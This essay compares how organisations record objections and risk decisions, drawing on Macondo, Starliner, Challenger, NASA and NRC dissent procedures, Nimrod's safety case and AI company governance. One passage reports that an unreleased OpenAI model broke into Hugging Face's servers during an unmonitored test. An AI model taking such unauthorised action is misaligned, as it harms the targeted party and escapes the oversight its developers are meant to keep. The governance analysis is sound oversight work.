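BP's plan of January 2010 would have required at least 11 centralizers, but its team had obtained only six. On 15 April Jesse Gagliano, a Halliburton engineer with an office on the same floor as BP's Macondo team, put fresh measurements of the well into a computer model, which showed that six would be inadequate, 10 would be better and 21 better still. He reported this to BP's engineers in person and by email. In response, Gregg Walz, who led the drilling engineers, got approval to fly 15 more to the rig by the next morning.

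The extra centralizers came with separate collars, which BP's engineers had not expected. John Guide, who led BP's wells team, cancelled them, and one BP engineer wrote to another, "But who cares, it's done, end of story". A letter from U.S. Congress (2010) to BP's chief executive quotes a BP official who wrote in an email "it will take 10 hours to install them" and "I do not like this", which suggests that BP wanted to save time. The chief counsel's fuller account shows that Guide also had an engineering reason, since loose collars might jam the casing on its way down. Brett Cocales, another BP engineer, agreed with Guide on "the risk/reward equation" because he would rather repair bad cement later than get the casing stuck.

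Together, these emails come quite close to a risk acceptance. They show who decided, what the alternative was and which risk BP preferred. But BP's staff were writing to each other, and they didn't clearly tell Halliburton what they had decided. Gagliano heard about the decision from a Halliburton colleague on the rig, asked BP to confirm it and got no reply.

Gagliano then ran the model again. The Los Angeles Times' *Gulf oil spill* (2010) reports that Halliburton rated the gas-flow problem as minor on 15 April and "severe" on 18 April. He sent the new report to BP at 9 p.m. on the 18th, attached to an email with the latest cementing procedures. Someone who opened the email for the procedures could easily have missed the warning. By then the crew had been lowering the casing since 3:30 that morning, so adding centralizers would presumably have meant pulling it back up.

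Even so, BP can't plausibly claim it knew nothing. Gagliano testified that he also spoke to BP employees about the risk, the Los Angeles Times reports. The chief counsel confirmed a conversation between Gagliano and Walz about channels in the cement on the morning of 19 April, after which Walz spoke to Guide. It is less clear whether Gagliano also pointed out the gas-flow rating to Walz, and an email with the rating in its subject line would have left no doubt.

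The warning also had faults. Gagliano's model used the wrong reservoir pressure and assumed seven evenly spaced centralizers, while BP used six and placed them unevenly. BP never asked for a run with the actual arrangement, and Halliburton never did one. The tester's 4% in the triage example could likewise be for the wrong version. The chief counsel considered the report unreliable as proof that the cement would fail, but it was the most accurate prediction anyone had before the blowout.

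Neither company appears to have understood the warning as one about a blowout. Both thought the worst outcome would be a repair, in which workers pump extra cement through holes in the casing. On the morning of 20 April they were satisfied with the cement job, and Halliburton's engineer on the rig wrote that "it went well". BP sent home a crew who had been waiting to run a cement test that would have cost about $128,000. Its criteria for running that test concerned fluid lost during pumping and did not include predicted channels.

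Other signs also pointed to trouble with the cement. In March a BP expert had advised that contact with the well's oil-based mud could make the foamed cement unstable. Laboratory tests before the blowout also showed a very low yield point, which can mean a slurry will not keep its solids suspended. The chief counsel listed 12 risk factors in all and found no sign that anyone at BP had considered them together. Transocean, whose crew worked on top of the well, never learned that Halliburton had recommended more centralizers.

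### The simulations Halliburton deleted

After the blowout, Halliburton relied heavily on the warning of 18 April to argue that BP's use of six centralizers had caused the cement to fail. The chief counsel noticed that Halliburton had not produced a corrected version of its model and inferred that the results were unfavourable.

That inference looks good in hindsight. In September 2013 Halliburton pleaded guilty to destroying evidence (Reuters, *Halliburton pleads guilty to destroying Gulf spill evidence*, 2013). According to the Justice Department's *Halliburton Pleads Guilty to Destruction of Evidence*, a Halliburton manager, Anthony Badalamenti, had a colleague simulate the cement job in May 2010 with six centralizers and with 21. The results differed little, and Badalamenti told the colleague to destroy them. In June a more experienced employee repeated the comparison and reached the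 same conclusion. Badalamenti told this employee to "get rid of" the results too, and forensic specialists could not recover them.

The warning survived, but Halliburton's staff destroyed later simulations suggesting that it might have mattered less than the company was claiming. The simulations were not conclusive, since the software was still in development, and they don't change what BP knew on 18 April. But BP would have wanted them for its defence. Halliburton received the maximum fine and three years' probation. The judge credited the company with reporting the deletions itself and trying hard to recover the data.

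### Starliner and the unanimous decision

In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner took two NASA astronauts to the International Space Station for a planned stay of about eight days. After its thrusters malfunctioned, NASA and Boeing tested them through the summer, and in September NASA brought the capsule back empty, as Aerospace America recounts. The astronauts returned on a SpaceX craft the following March.

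Rumours of heated arguments and formal dissents circulated during the summer. According to The Space Review, NASA officials replied that there was nothing to dissent from because there was no consensus yet on what to do. Officials later described NASA's decision as unanimous. Steve Stich, who managed NASA's commercial crew program, would not call the discussions heated but admitted to "some tension in the room".

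The officials had a point, because a dissent needs a decision to oppose. But this means people could argue for weeks without creating a formal dissent, and someone who later read only the final decision would not know they had disagreed.

NASA's investigators took a much harsher view in their report, which NASA released on 19 February 2026. They blamed "leadership missteps and cultural breakdowns" as well as faulty hardware, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Republic World's *Technical Difficulties Apparent* (2026) adds that they described communication breakdowns and unprofessional conduct. Boeing told KQ2 that it had since made "significant cultural changes". NASA coordinated the redactions in the public version with Boeing, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* (2026). That may be a reasonable way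 to protect commercial information, but it gave Boeing, a party to the disagreement, some say in what outsiders can read about it.

NASA also started its investigation late, setting up the Starliner team only in early 2025, about eight months after the launch. It did not declare a mishap during the flight, but in 2026 it classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* explains that declaring a mishap ensures an investigation independent of the teams involved, and that declaring it early lets investigators begin sooner. An AI company that is slow to call something an incident will probably also investigate late, after people have forgotten what they said and routine logs have expired.

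### Would better paperwork have been enough?

Better records could have fixed some of these failures with little extra work. Thiokol could have faxed the engineers' objection along with the approval, and Gagliano could have put his warning at the top of the email and asked who at BP would answer it. If BP had held its own copy of Halliburton's simulations, deleting the originals would not have destroyed the record.

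The sociologist Diane Vaughan gives a reason to doubt that this is enough. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 2015; first published in 1996) rejects the popular story that NASA's managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives under schedule pressure. In Psych Safety's summary of the argument, the managers broke no rules and did not understand that lives were at risk. Vaughan looked into apparent violations and found that they complied with NASA's rules, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*.

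Vaughan calls what went wrong the *normalization of deviance*. Shuttles came back with damaged O-rings, engineers studied the damage, managers formally accepted it, and the shuttles flew again. Each time, the accepted damage became the standard for judging the next flight. Vaughan told Astronomy, in *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster*, that this went on "until accepting the failure was normal and routine for them".

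The Commission's own evidence supports much of this. NASA had listed the O-rings since 1982 as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In 1985 it placed a formal constraint on launches because of O-ring damage, and Mulloy waived it six times in a row. After the accident, Aldrich went back through the readiness reviews and found that an early one gave figures for the erosion, a later one only referred to those figures, and the reviews after that merely noted another instance that was "not of concern". Marshall did not classify the erosion as an anomaly, so it never entered the anomaly tracking system. NASA's extensive paperwork had made the danger look ordinary, and the safety case for Britain's Nimrod aircraft had a similar weakness.

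The two accounts largely agree on this history. The Rogers Commission also concluded that NASA and Thiokol came to treat the joint as "an acceptable flight risk". The accounts differ more about the night before the launch. The Commission found that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer". In Vaughan's account, the managers were applying their usual standards of proof and the engineers, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, did not have enough data to persuade them.

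Mulloy thought he was not obliged to tell Aldrich about the dispute, because no launch rule prevented the launch and Thiokol had withdrawn its objection. Aldrich testified that the program's requirements did oblige Marshall to report critical problems, but he supposed that Marshall's staff had not considered this one significant enough. Both can be right, because the duty to report depended on somebody's judgement of what was critical, and years of successful flights with damaged seals had shaped that judgement. If another form had asked for critical problems, staff would probably have listed none.

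Vaughan's argument also applies to Macondo, perhaps more strongly. BP's engineers knew about the predicted channels and believed they were risking having to make a repair. Gagliano might not have changed their minds with a clearer email unless he had warned that the well could blow out, and he doesn't seem to have thought it could.

It is less convincing about why Thiokol's warning failed on the night before the launch. Boisjoly, Thompson and McDonald had not come to see a launch at 29°F as normal. They needed a rule that sent any contractor's objection to Aldrich and Moore, even if the contractor later withdrew it or Mulloy thought it unimportant. My guess is that this rule would have stopped the launch, but I am cautious about that because Rockwell told Aldrich directly about the ice that morning, and he let the countdown continue after asking NASA's own engineers about it.

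## Minutes and formal dissent procedures

The Rogers Commission had to reconstruct what Thiokol discussed during its half hour off the line before the *Challenger* launch mainly from what people remembered. Minutes, the official written account of a meeting, are meant to avoid this reliance on memory. But they help a dissenter only if the minute-taker records the dissent, and the usual conventions of minute-taking discourage that. Some organisations therefore also have a formal dissent procedure, in which an employee files an objection and a manager has to answer it.

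### What minutes usually contain

Most minutes list the date, the people present, the documents they had, the decisions and the follow-up tasks. They usually omit who argued for what, and anything people settled beforehand in a chat channel. *Robert's Rules of Order*, the manual that many American boards and societies follow, advises secretaries to record what the group did rather than what its members said. There are decent reasons for this, since short minutes get read and people argue more freely if nobody is attaching their names to their half-formed remarks.

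The law mostly leaves the level of detail in minutes open. Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires companies to keep minutes of directors' meetings for at least ten years and treats minutes signed by the chair as evidence of what happened. It does not specify how much of the debate the minutes should cover.

People who disagree but stay silent can be taken to have agreed. Under the Model Business Corporation Act, a template that many US states follow, a director who attends a meeting generally counts as having agreed to what it decided. To avoid this, the director can have a dissent or abstention entered in the minutes, or give written notice of it by the end of the meeting or immediately afterwards. Later readers will tend to assume the same agreement from an engineer listed as attending a launch meeting, even though the engineer is not a director.

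### One meeting in three styles

Suppose the triage company holds its launch meeting on 6 March. Osei, the chief medical officer, is in the chair. Lin runs the product, and Patel is the tester who objected on 3 March. A secretary who records decisions only might write:

> 6 March. Present: Osei (chair), Lin, Patel. Decision: launch on 10 March. Action: Lin to tell the developer.

With reasons, the same minute might read:

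> 6 March. Present: Osei (chair), Lin, Patel. Patel objected to the launch because the model missed 20 of 500 emergencies (4%) in testing and the agreed limit is 1%. Osei decided to launch on 10 March because nurses check every patient. Patel maintained the objection. Action: Lin to tell the developer. Attached: test report of 3 March.

A verbatim record of the part that matters might be:

> Patel said, "It missed twenty of the five hundred. That's four percent, and we agreed on one." Lin said, "But the nurses look at everyone anyway." Patel said, "In the daytime, yes. I'm not sure about nights." Osei said, "OK. I don't love it, but let's go on the tenth." Lin said, "I'll tell the developer."

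Each version supports different conclusions after a patient has died.

| What a later reader wants to prove | Decisions only | Decisions with reasons | Verbatim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osei made the decision | No, only that the meeting did | Yes | Yes |
| Osei had heard the 4% figure | No | Yes | Yes |
| Patel still objected at the end | No, and Patel looks like a supporter | Yes | Unclear |
| Osei relied on the nurses' checks | No | Yes | Only by inference |
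| Osei had heard the doubt about nights | No | No | Yes |

The minute with reasons is the most useful of the three, but it is slightly wrong. Osei never gave a reason for going ahead. The secretary took one from Lin's remark and left out Patel's doubt about nights, which may be the most important thing anyone said. If Osei signs the minutes without comment, the nurses become the official reason for the launch.

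A simple remedy is to send the draft minutes to everyone within a day and let the objector correct the passage about the objection. Patel could then add, "Patel doubts that nurses check every patient at night." Osei would have to find out whether they do, or sign minutes showing that nobody had found out. The correction should have its own date, because a sentence Patel added on 7 March is much better evidence than one added after the first death.

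People may speak differently in a meeting when they know that others will read every word, so a verbatim record is not necessarily the safest choice, even though software can now produce one at almost no cost. Some evidence comes from the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, which publishes a short statement with the votes, minutes that summarize the discussion mostly without names, and full transcripts about five years later. Until 1993, most of its members did not know that staff were keeping transcripts. The economists Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members voiced less disagreement with the chairman's proposals once they knew that the public would eventually read the transcripts. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat later found signs that less experienced members conformed more but also prepared better.

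That evidence comes from one committee with an unusual job, and other things about the committee changed during the 1990s. It is still a reason not to make a transcript the only official record of a launch meeting. Minutes that record reasons, and that the people named in them have corrected, give a later reader most of what matters and let people think aloud.

### NASA's formal dissent process

The content of minutes depends on the chair and the secretary, but a formal dissent procedure lets an objector start a record without their permission. NASA sets out its procedure in its program management requirements, NPR 7120.5, where the term has changed from "dissenting opinion" to "formal dissent".

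Someone on a NASA team who disagrees with a decision can either support it anyway or dissent formally. A formal dissent is a substantive disagreement that the person thinks is important enough for higher management to review, and the person must ask for that review. It can concern engineering, safety, medical matters or money.

If there is time, the two sides then write a joint memo. It sets out the facts they agree on, each side's position with its reasons and consequences, and what each side recommends. Both sides approve the memo, send it to the next level of management, and notify the level above that. In an emergency, they can present the dispute together orally and do the paperwork afterwards. The manager who decides has to document the decision and send it to the dissenter and the notified managers, and it goes into the project's records. A dissenter who is still unhappy can appeal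 one level at a time, up to NASA's Administrator.

None of this has a fixed deadline, but managers are expected to act in time for the answer to matter. NASA also does not routinely publish dissents.

A joint memo needs the approval of someone from each side, whereas Thiokol's fax needed only Kilminster's signature. Writing down the agreed facts also shows whether the dispute is about data or about how much risk to take. In the triage case, Patel and Lin would agree on 20 misses in 500. They would quickly find that neither knew what happened at night, and they could ask the hospital. The drawback is that a joint memo needs some cooperation from the person on the other side, who may be the dissenter's boss.

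NASA's best-known recorded dissent since *Challenger* came from two of its most senior officials. In June 2006, NASA was preparing to launch the shuttle *Discovery* with foam ramps on its fuel tank that could shed pieces. Foam falling from a fuel tank had fatally damaged the shuttle *Columbia* three years earlier. Christopher Scolese, the chief engineer, and Bryan O'Connor, the chief safety officer, opposed launching until NASA had redesigned the ramps. Michael Griffin, the Administrator, decided to launch anyway. Scolese and O'Connor signed the flight readiness papers but wrote on them that they were "no-go". They did not fight the decision further because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle.

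*Discovery* launched on 4 July and came back safely. Scolese and O'Connor had warned of a risk rather than predicted a crash, so the safe return does not show that they were wrong. Their notes recorded who objected, that they feared losing the vehicle more than the crew, and who took responsibility. If the flight had gone badly, nobody could have claimed that the decision to launch was unanimous. But both men sat on the review, and a junior engineer would need more courage to write "no-go".

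NASA does not appear to publish regular figures on how many people dissent formally or how often they win. The process also does not allow formal dissent until there is a decision to oppose, a gap that the Starliner dispute exposed.

### Two procedures at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, avoids that gap with one procedure for drafts and another for decisions, set out in directives from 2014 and 2015.

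*Non-concurrence* lets NRC staff object to a document while it is still a draft. Before the NRC issues an inspection report or a licensing document, the staff who worked on it sign to show that they concur. An employee who disagrees can give reasons on a non-concurrence form. The managers responsible for the document reply on the same form and state what they changed, if anything. The official who signs the document must consider the form first. The document normally waits for the managers' reply, so they have an incentive to write one. The form stays with the document's file, and the employee can ask the NRC to make it public.

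A *differing professional opinion* is for positions that the agency has already adopted. It takes longer:

1. The employee files a form that describes the agency's position, explains why it is wrong and predicts what could happen if the agency keeps it.
2. The manager of the program checks that the matter qualifies. Pay disputes and other personnel grievances do not.
3. A senior manager in the responsible office appoints a panel, usually of three people, including one from a list of names that the employee proposes.
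4. The panel meets the employee, agrees on a written summary of the concerns, investigates and writes a report.
5. The senior manager sends the employee a written decision. The target for a routine case is roughly four months.
6. The employee can appeal, usually to the executive director for operations, the most senior member of the NRC's staff, who also replies in writing.

The NRC can publish the whole file if the employee wants it to, after removing sensitive information.

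Michael Peck used both procedures over the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, where he had been the NRC's senior resident inspector. Geologists had found a new fault just offshore, and Peck thought nearby faults could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for. He filed a non-concurrence in 2012 and a differing professional opinion in July 2013, arguing that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that it could withstand the shaking. The panel and the senior manager disagreed because they thought earlier studies of a larger fault already covered the danger. Peck appealed, and the executive director rejected his appeal in September 2014.

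The case took about 14 months, well over the target, and the plant kept running throughout. The Associated Press obtained Peck's filing and reported on it in August 2014, before the NRC released it. But the published file contains Peck's argument, the panel's reply and the reasons for rejecting the appeal, so an outside seismologist can judge whose argument was stronger. No comparable record is public for any of the disputed approvals at OpenAI.

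The NRC has a few thousand staff and usually receives only a handful of differing professional opinions a year. Some staff prefer to bypass this process. In 2016, seven NRC engineers worried about a weakness in the electrical systems of nuclear plants filed a petition through a process meant for the general public.

Fear of retaliation is probably part of the explanation. The NRC forbids retaliation against people who use either procedure, but in a 2018 agency study, some employees who had filed believed that managers had punished them for it, and others had become more reluctant to speak up. These are people's own accounts, and a manager may have had other grounds for a poor appraisal, but employees deciding whether to file will go by what their colleagues believe happened.

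### What AI companies provide

OpenAI's closest equivalent is its Safety Advisory Group, a body of company leaders that reviews the most dangerous capabilities of its models. It is separate from the safety board that OpenAI once ran with Microsoft. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff give the group one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards, including the residual risk with those safeguards in place. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose conditions.

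The chief executive, or a person the chief executive chooses, then receives the recommendation, makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. Management can also decide without the group, so the group cannot block a launch by delaying. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review a decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI commits to documenting the reports that the group receives, its decision and its reasoning. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. Records like these could have helped Helen Toner when she was trying to find out which GPT-4 enhancements had gone through review.

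The chair of OpenAI's advisory group makes any final decisions for the group, and the procedure doesn't provide for a member who disagrees to attach a dissent. If management rejects the group's advice, the chief executive doesn't have to tell the group why in writing. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but it can do that without mentioning that the advisers recommended against deployment.

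OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with laws in California and the EU, partly fills the second gap. It commits OpenAI to documenting why a model's risks are acceptable and what could make that justification fail. The group's recommendations inform this documentation. A careful writer would presumably address an unfavourable recommendation there, but OpenAI does not explicitly require it.

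*AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the group. This would make the group much stronger, but it would also give a veto to people whom those leaders appoint for one-year terms. Requiring the leaders to answer the group in writing would be a smaller change, and it would help even if the leaders were usually right.

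The group's rules also focus on deployment. In July 2026, during a test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. A minute that gave reasons would show who made that judgement, on what evidence, and whether anybody disagreed. In August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, and it could use the rewrite to require such a record for risky tests as well as launches.

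Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff can anonymously report a possible breach of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of it. Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation, to investigate, and to document corrective action if a report proves correct. It also promises a route to the board for reports about the officer. It does not promise the reporter a reasoned reply. In answers published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), Anthropic said its whistleblowing policy was not yet public and that it expected to share more soon. OpenAI's whistleblowing policy was already public.

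A channel for reporting policy breaches is not quite a dissent procedure, because an engineer who thinks Anthropic followed every rule and still made a dangerous decision has no breach to report.

### The internal channel in SB 53

Since January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has required the largest developers to give certain employees a way to report dangers anonymously. The developer must update the reporter monthly on its investigation and response. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out anyone the report accuses.

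SB 53 also forbids retaliation. An employee who sues has to show that their report contributed to the punishment, and the company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway. A company can meet this demanding standard much more easily if it wrote down its reasons at the time. If the employee wins, the company may have to pay their legal fees.

The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The report must concern a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic" risk, broadly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The list does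 not include outside evaluators or journalists, though other laws may protect some disclosures to them.

SB 53 would not help Patel. The triage company does not train frontier models, and a model that misses 4% of emergencies harms patients in separate incidents rather than many at once.

The monthly update is the closest SB 53 comes to requiring an answer, but the update need not be in writing or address the employee's argument. A company could comply by telling the employee every month that the investigation is continuing. An employee who gets such an update by phone should confirm it by email.

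| Procedure | Who can use it | Written answer to the objector? | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA formal dissent | Members of NASA teams | Yes | Appeal up to the Administrator |
| NRC non-concurrence | Staff involved with a draft | Yes, on the same form | File a differing professional opinion |
| NRC differing professional opinion | NRC staff | Yes, after a panel's report | Appeal to the executive director |
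| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | The group itself | Not required, though OpenAI documents why it accepts a risk | A board committee may review the decision, and the board may reverse it |
| Anthropic's breach reports | Anthropic staff | Not promised | The board, for reports about the officer in charge |
| SB 53 internal channel | Staff who handle the gravest risks | Only a monthly update, possibly oral | Attorney general or federal authority |

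Both government agencies must answer the objector. The AI companies and SB 53 offer investigation, confidentiality and protection, which are more useful to someone reporting wrongdoing than to an engineer who thinks an honest colleague has made a mistake.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni became public on 1 October 2026. It shows what can happen when the rules for raising concerns with outsiders are unclear, or when people disagree about whether they are clear. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate independently. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, Balesni also worked on the investigation, and Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

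OpenAI denies that the dismissals had anything to do with dissent. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that the company first said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the break-in. On 9 October it posted that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) adds that OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

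The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, had published their side the day before in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, its Mission Advisory Council and the board's Safety and Security Committee. They deny leaking a story about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information and say they believe their dealings with outsiders never went beyond what their jobs required. They write that the investigation had no precedent, that "internal policies were being developed in real time", and that Korbak tried to follow the policies as they stood. Balesni was working with other companies on ways to keep AI models monitorable. According to the letter, he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

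Wang's case is different. OpenAI had given her access to an executive's email for recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. According to the letter, her inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own, she opened a sensitive one by accident, and she told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI refers to "clear policies", while the researchers say the policies were still changing. Both could be right. A general rule against sharing confidential information may have been clear, even though nobody had settled what Korbak could tell METR during an investigation that OpenAI had requested. OpenAI treats the three as a group in its public statements, so it is also possible that one of them broke a clear rule and another did not.

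OpenAI may have good reasons for not publishing details about former employees, but it also seems to have given them little in writing. Korbak says the company told him orally that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. If so, he and OpenAI have different accounts of the reason and no shared text to compare them with. The researchers also write that they are rumoured to have shared a board-level memo, and that nobody at OpenAI ever asked them about it.

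Wang's account is the easiest to check, because her requests to IT and her message to the executive should have dates. For Korbak and Balesni, an investigator would want the policy on outside organisations as it stood in August, any approvals from their managers, and the messages they sent. OpenAI presumably holds nearly all of these records. METR would have copies of anything Korbak sent it, but a former employee whose badge has just been taken usually has no copies.

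The public evidence does not show whether the dismissals were justified. The researchers' complaint about unclear rules is stronger, because it can be valid even if one of them misjudged what to share. They asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. This modest request would also benefit the company, because a dismissal is much easier to defend if everyone has read the rule it was based on.

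They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR. So far it has not. On 16 November the company announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it was placing four outside groups, including METR, inside OpenAI. The protocols for these assessments cover dispute resolution and the assessors' discussions with employees. Sam Altman had already promised such access in September, so the letter may have had little effect on the decision. Written protocols should at least help the next person in Korbak's position know what they can say.

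OpenAI is not the only company with unclear confidentiality rules. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) notes that US labour regulators found some of Meta's confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses illegally broad. When a rule forbids too much, employees have to guess which parts the company will enforce.

### Is formal dissent too rare or too defensive to be useful?

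A sceptic could say that these procedures hardly matter because few people use them, and those who do may mainly be protecting themselves.

The low numbers are hard to interpret. If the NRC receives five differing professional opinions in a year, staff may be settling nearly all their disputes informally, or they may be afraid to file. An organisation can find out which by asking staff anonymously whether they had a serious objection in the past year and what they did about it. If 200 people had one and five filed, the procedure is failing, unless most of the others say that somebody dealt with their objection. The NRC's study and the engineers' petition suggest that fear explains at least part of the low number at the NRC.

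Even a rarely used procedure can affect ordinary arguments, because a manager who knows that an engineer can send a dispute two levels up has a reason to take it seriously in the first meeting. This effect is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it, and it depends on staff believing that a filing would get a fair answer. OpenAI staff probably became less confident of that in October, whoever was right about the dismissals.

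Defensive filing is a more serious worry. Someone who mainly wants protection will list every conceivable risk so they can claim to have warned of whatever goes wrong. A manager who receives 40 vague risks learns almost nothing, and a lawyer can later pick out the one that came true.

To discourage this, the form should require objectors to state the decision they want changed, their evidence, and what would make them withdraw the objection. Patel can do so in three sentences: the launch should be delayed, the model missed 20 of 500 emergencies, and Patel will withdraw the objection if a retest shows that the model misses no more than 1%. Someone with only a general sense of unease will find it difficult to say what would make them withdraw. They should still be able to raise the concern, but as a warning rather than a formal objection. NASA's joint memo has a similar effect, because the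 other side is unlikely to sign a list of agreed facts that contains 40 speculations.

An objection can be correct even when the person making it wants to protect themselves. Boisjoly's notebook entry the night before the *Challenger* launch protected his reputation and was also correct.

Answering objections takes a modest amount of time if the procedure is simple. Suppose each objection takes 20 hours to answer properly and only one in 50 reveals a real problem. That is 1,000 hours per problem found, or about six months of one person's time. In the triage example, a miss rate of 4% instead of 1% means 15 more missed emergencies among every 10,000 patients, so the time is clearly worth it. It is harder to justify if every objection goes to a three-person panel and takes 14 months, as Peck's did. For an AI company that releases a new model every few weeks, something like non-concurrence seems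 the better starting point. The objector would file one form, the person responsible would reply in writing, and nobody would sign off on the launch until that reply was in.

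## Safety cases and published outside review

A written reply deals with one objection. Readers can see how much of the case for launching depends on the disputed point only if someone writes down the whole argument. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988, and its nuclear sites and armed forces use them too. Since 2025 Anthropic has published similar arguments about its AI models, and METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, has published its disagreements with them.

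### A small safety case

A safety case starts with a *claim*, such as "the triage model is safe enough to use." The *evidence* is whatever supports the claim, usually test results and procedures, and the *argument* is the reasoning for why that evidence is good enough. The *context* is the set of conditions under which the claim is supposed to hold. Most claims rest on smaller claims, each with its own evidence.

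Suppose Lin, who runs the product at the triage company, wrote a safety case in February, before Patel's test.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Main claim | The model is safe enough to sort arriving patients from 10 March |
| Context | February version of the model; one patient in 20 is an emergency; agreed limit of 1% missed |
| Argument | The model misses very few emergencies, and nurses catch some of those it misses |
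| Claim 1 | The model misses at most 1% of emergencies |
| Evidence for claim 1 | The developer's test, with 4 misses among 500 emergencies (0.8%) |
| Claim 2 | A nurse checks every patient |
| Evidence for claim 2 | The hospital's written procedure |

A *defeater* is a recorded reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence in a safety case. Patel's objection that the model missed 20 of 500 emergencies is a defeater for claim 1. Patel's doubt about nights is a defeater for claim 2, because a written procedure is poor evidence of what nurses actually do at night. With both in the table, Osei can see that the launch depends entirely on the nurses if claim 1 fails.

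### Three ways the objection can end

The developer may be able to answer the objection. Suppose it updates the model on 5 March, and Patel retests it on 8 March and finds only 3 misses. If the retest included 500 emergencies, the observed miss rate is 0.6%, but a model with a true miss rate of 1% would miss 3 or fewer about 26% of the time. With 1,000 emergencies, it would do so only about 1% of the time, and Patel could withdraw the objection with much more confidence. Lin should keep the objection in the safety case with the answer beside it, because after a death an investigator may want to judge whether the answer was adequate.

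Osei could also accept the problem as *residual risk*, the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. Lin would then have to remove Claim 1, because it is false, and could replace it with a claim that the model and the nurses together miss at most 1% of emergencies. Among 10,000 patients, the model misses 20 of 500 emergencies, so the nurses would have to catch at least 15 of those 20.

Suppose nurses catch 90% of the model's misses by day, but 30% of emergencies arrive at night, when nobody checks. The model misses 14 emergencies by day, and about 1.4 of these get past the nurses. It misses another 6 at night, and nobody catches them. In total, about 7.4 emergencies are missed, or about 1.5%. Osei might decide that this is tolerable, but the safety case would then have to state 1.5%, and Osei would need consent from the developer, which also agreed to the 1% limit.

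If the developer insists on 1% and the hospital has no nurse to spare at night, the objection defeats the claim. A narrower claim may still hold, because 1.4 misses among 350 daytime emergencies is only 0.4%, so the companies could launch on 10 March for daytime use only. Without the safety case, Osei and Patel might have spent the meeting arguing about whether to launch at all, when the problem was with night-time use.

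### The Nimrod Review

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire in the air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had most likely leaked onto a very hot air duct. The aircraft's safety case, drawn up between 2001 and 2005, should have caught this danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*.

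BAE Systems, which was responsible for the aircraft's design, did most of the work. Its customer was the Ministry of Defence team that managed the Nimrod fleet, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the team's independent adviser.

According to the review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, 40% of the hazards were still "Open" and 30% were "Unclassified" at the end of BAE's work. Some hazards were both, including H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire at the hot duct.

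The three organisations signed the work off anyway. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the ministry's team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had completed the task properly. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had deliberately not disclosed how much it had left unfinished. The other two could have found out by reading BAE's reports, but QinetiQ, the team's adviser, gave its approval without reading them, in effect taking BAE's word for it. The ministry's team had given the project to a fairly junior person with too little supervision, and could point to QinetiQ's approval.

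All this stemmed from a belief that the Nimrod must be safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. People treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed, much as NASA's reviewers came to treat damaged O-rings as normal.

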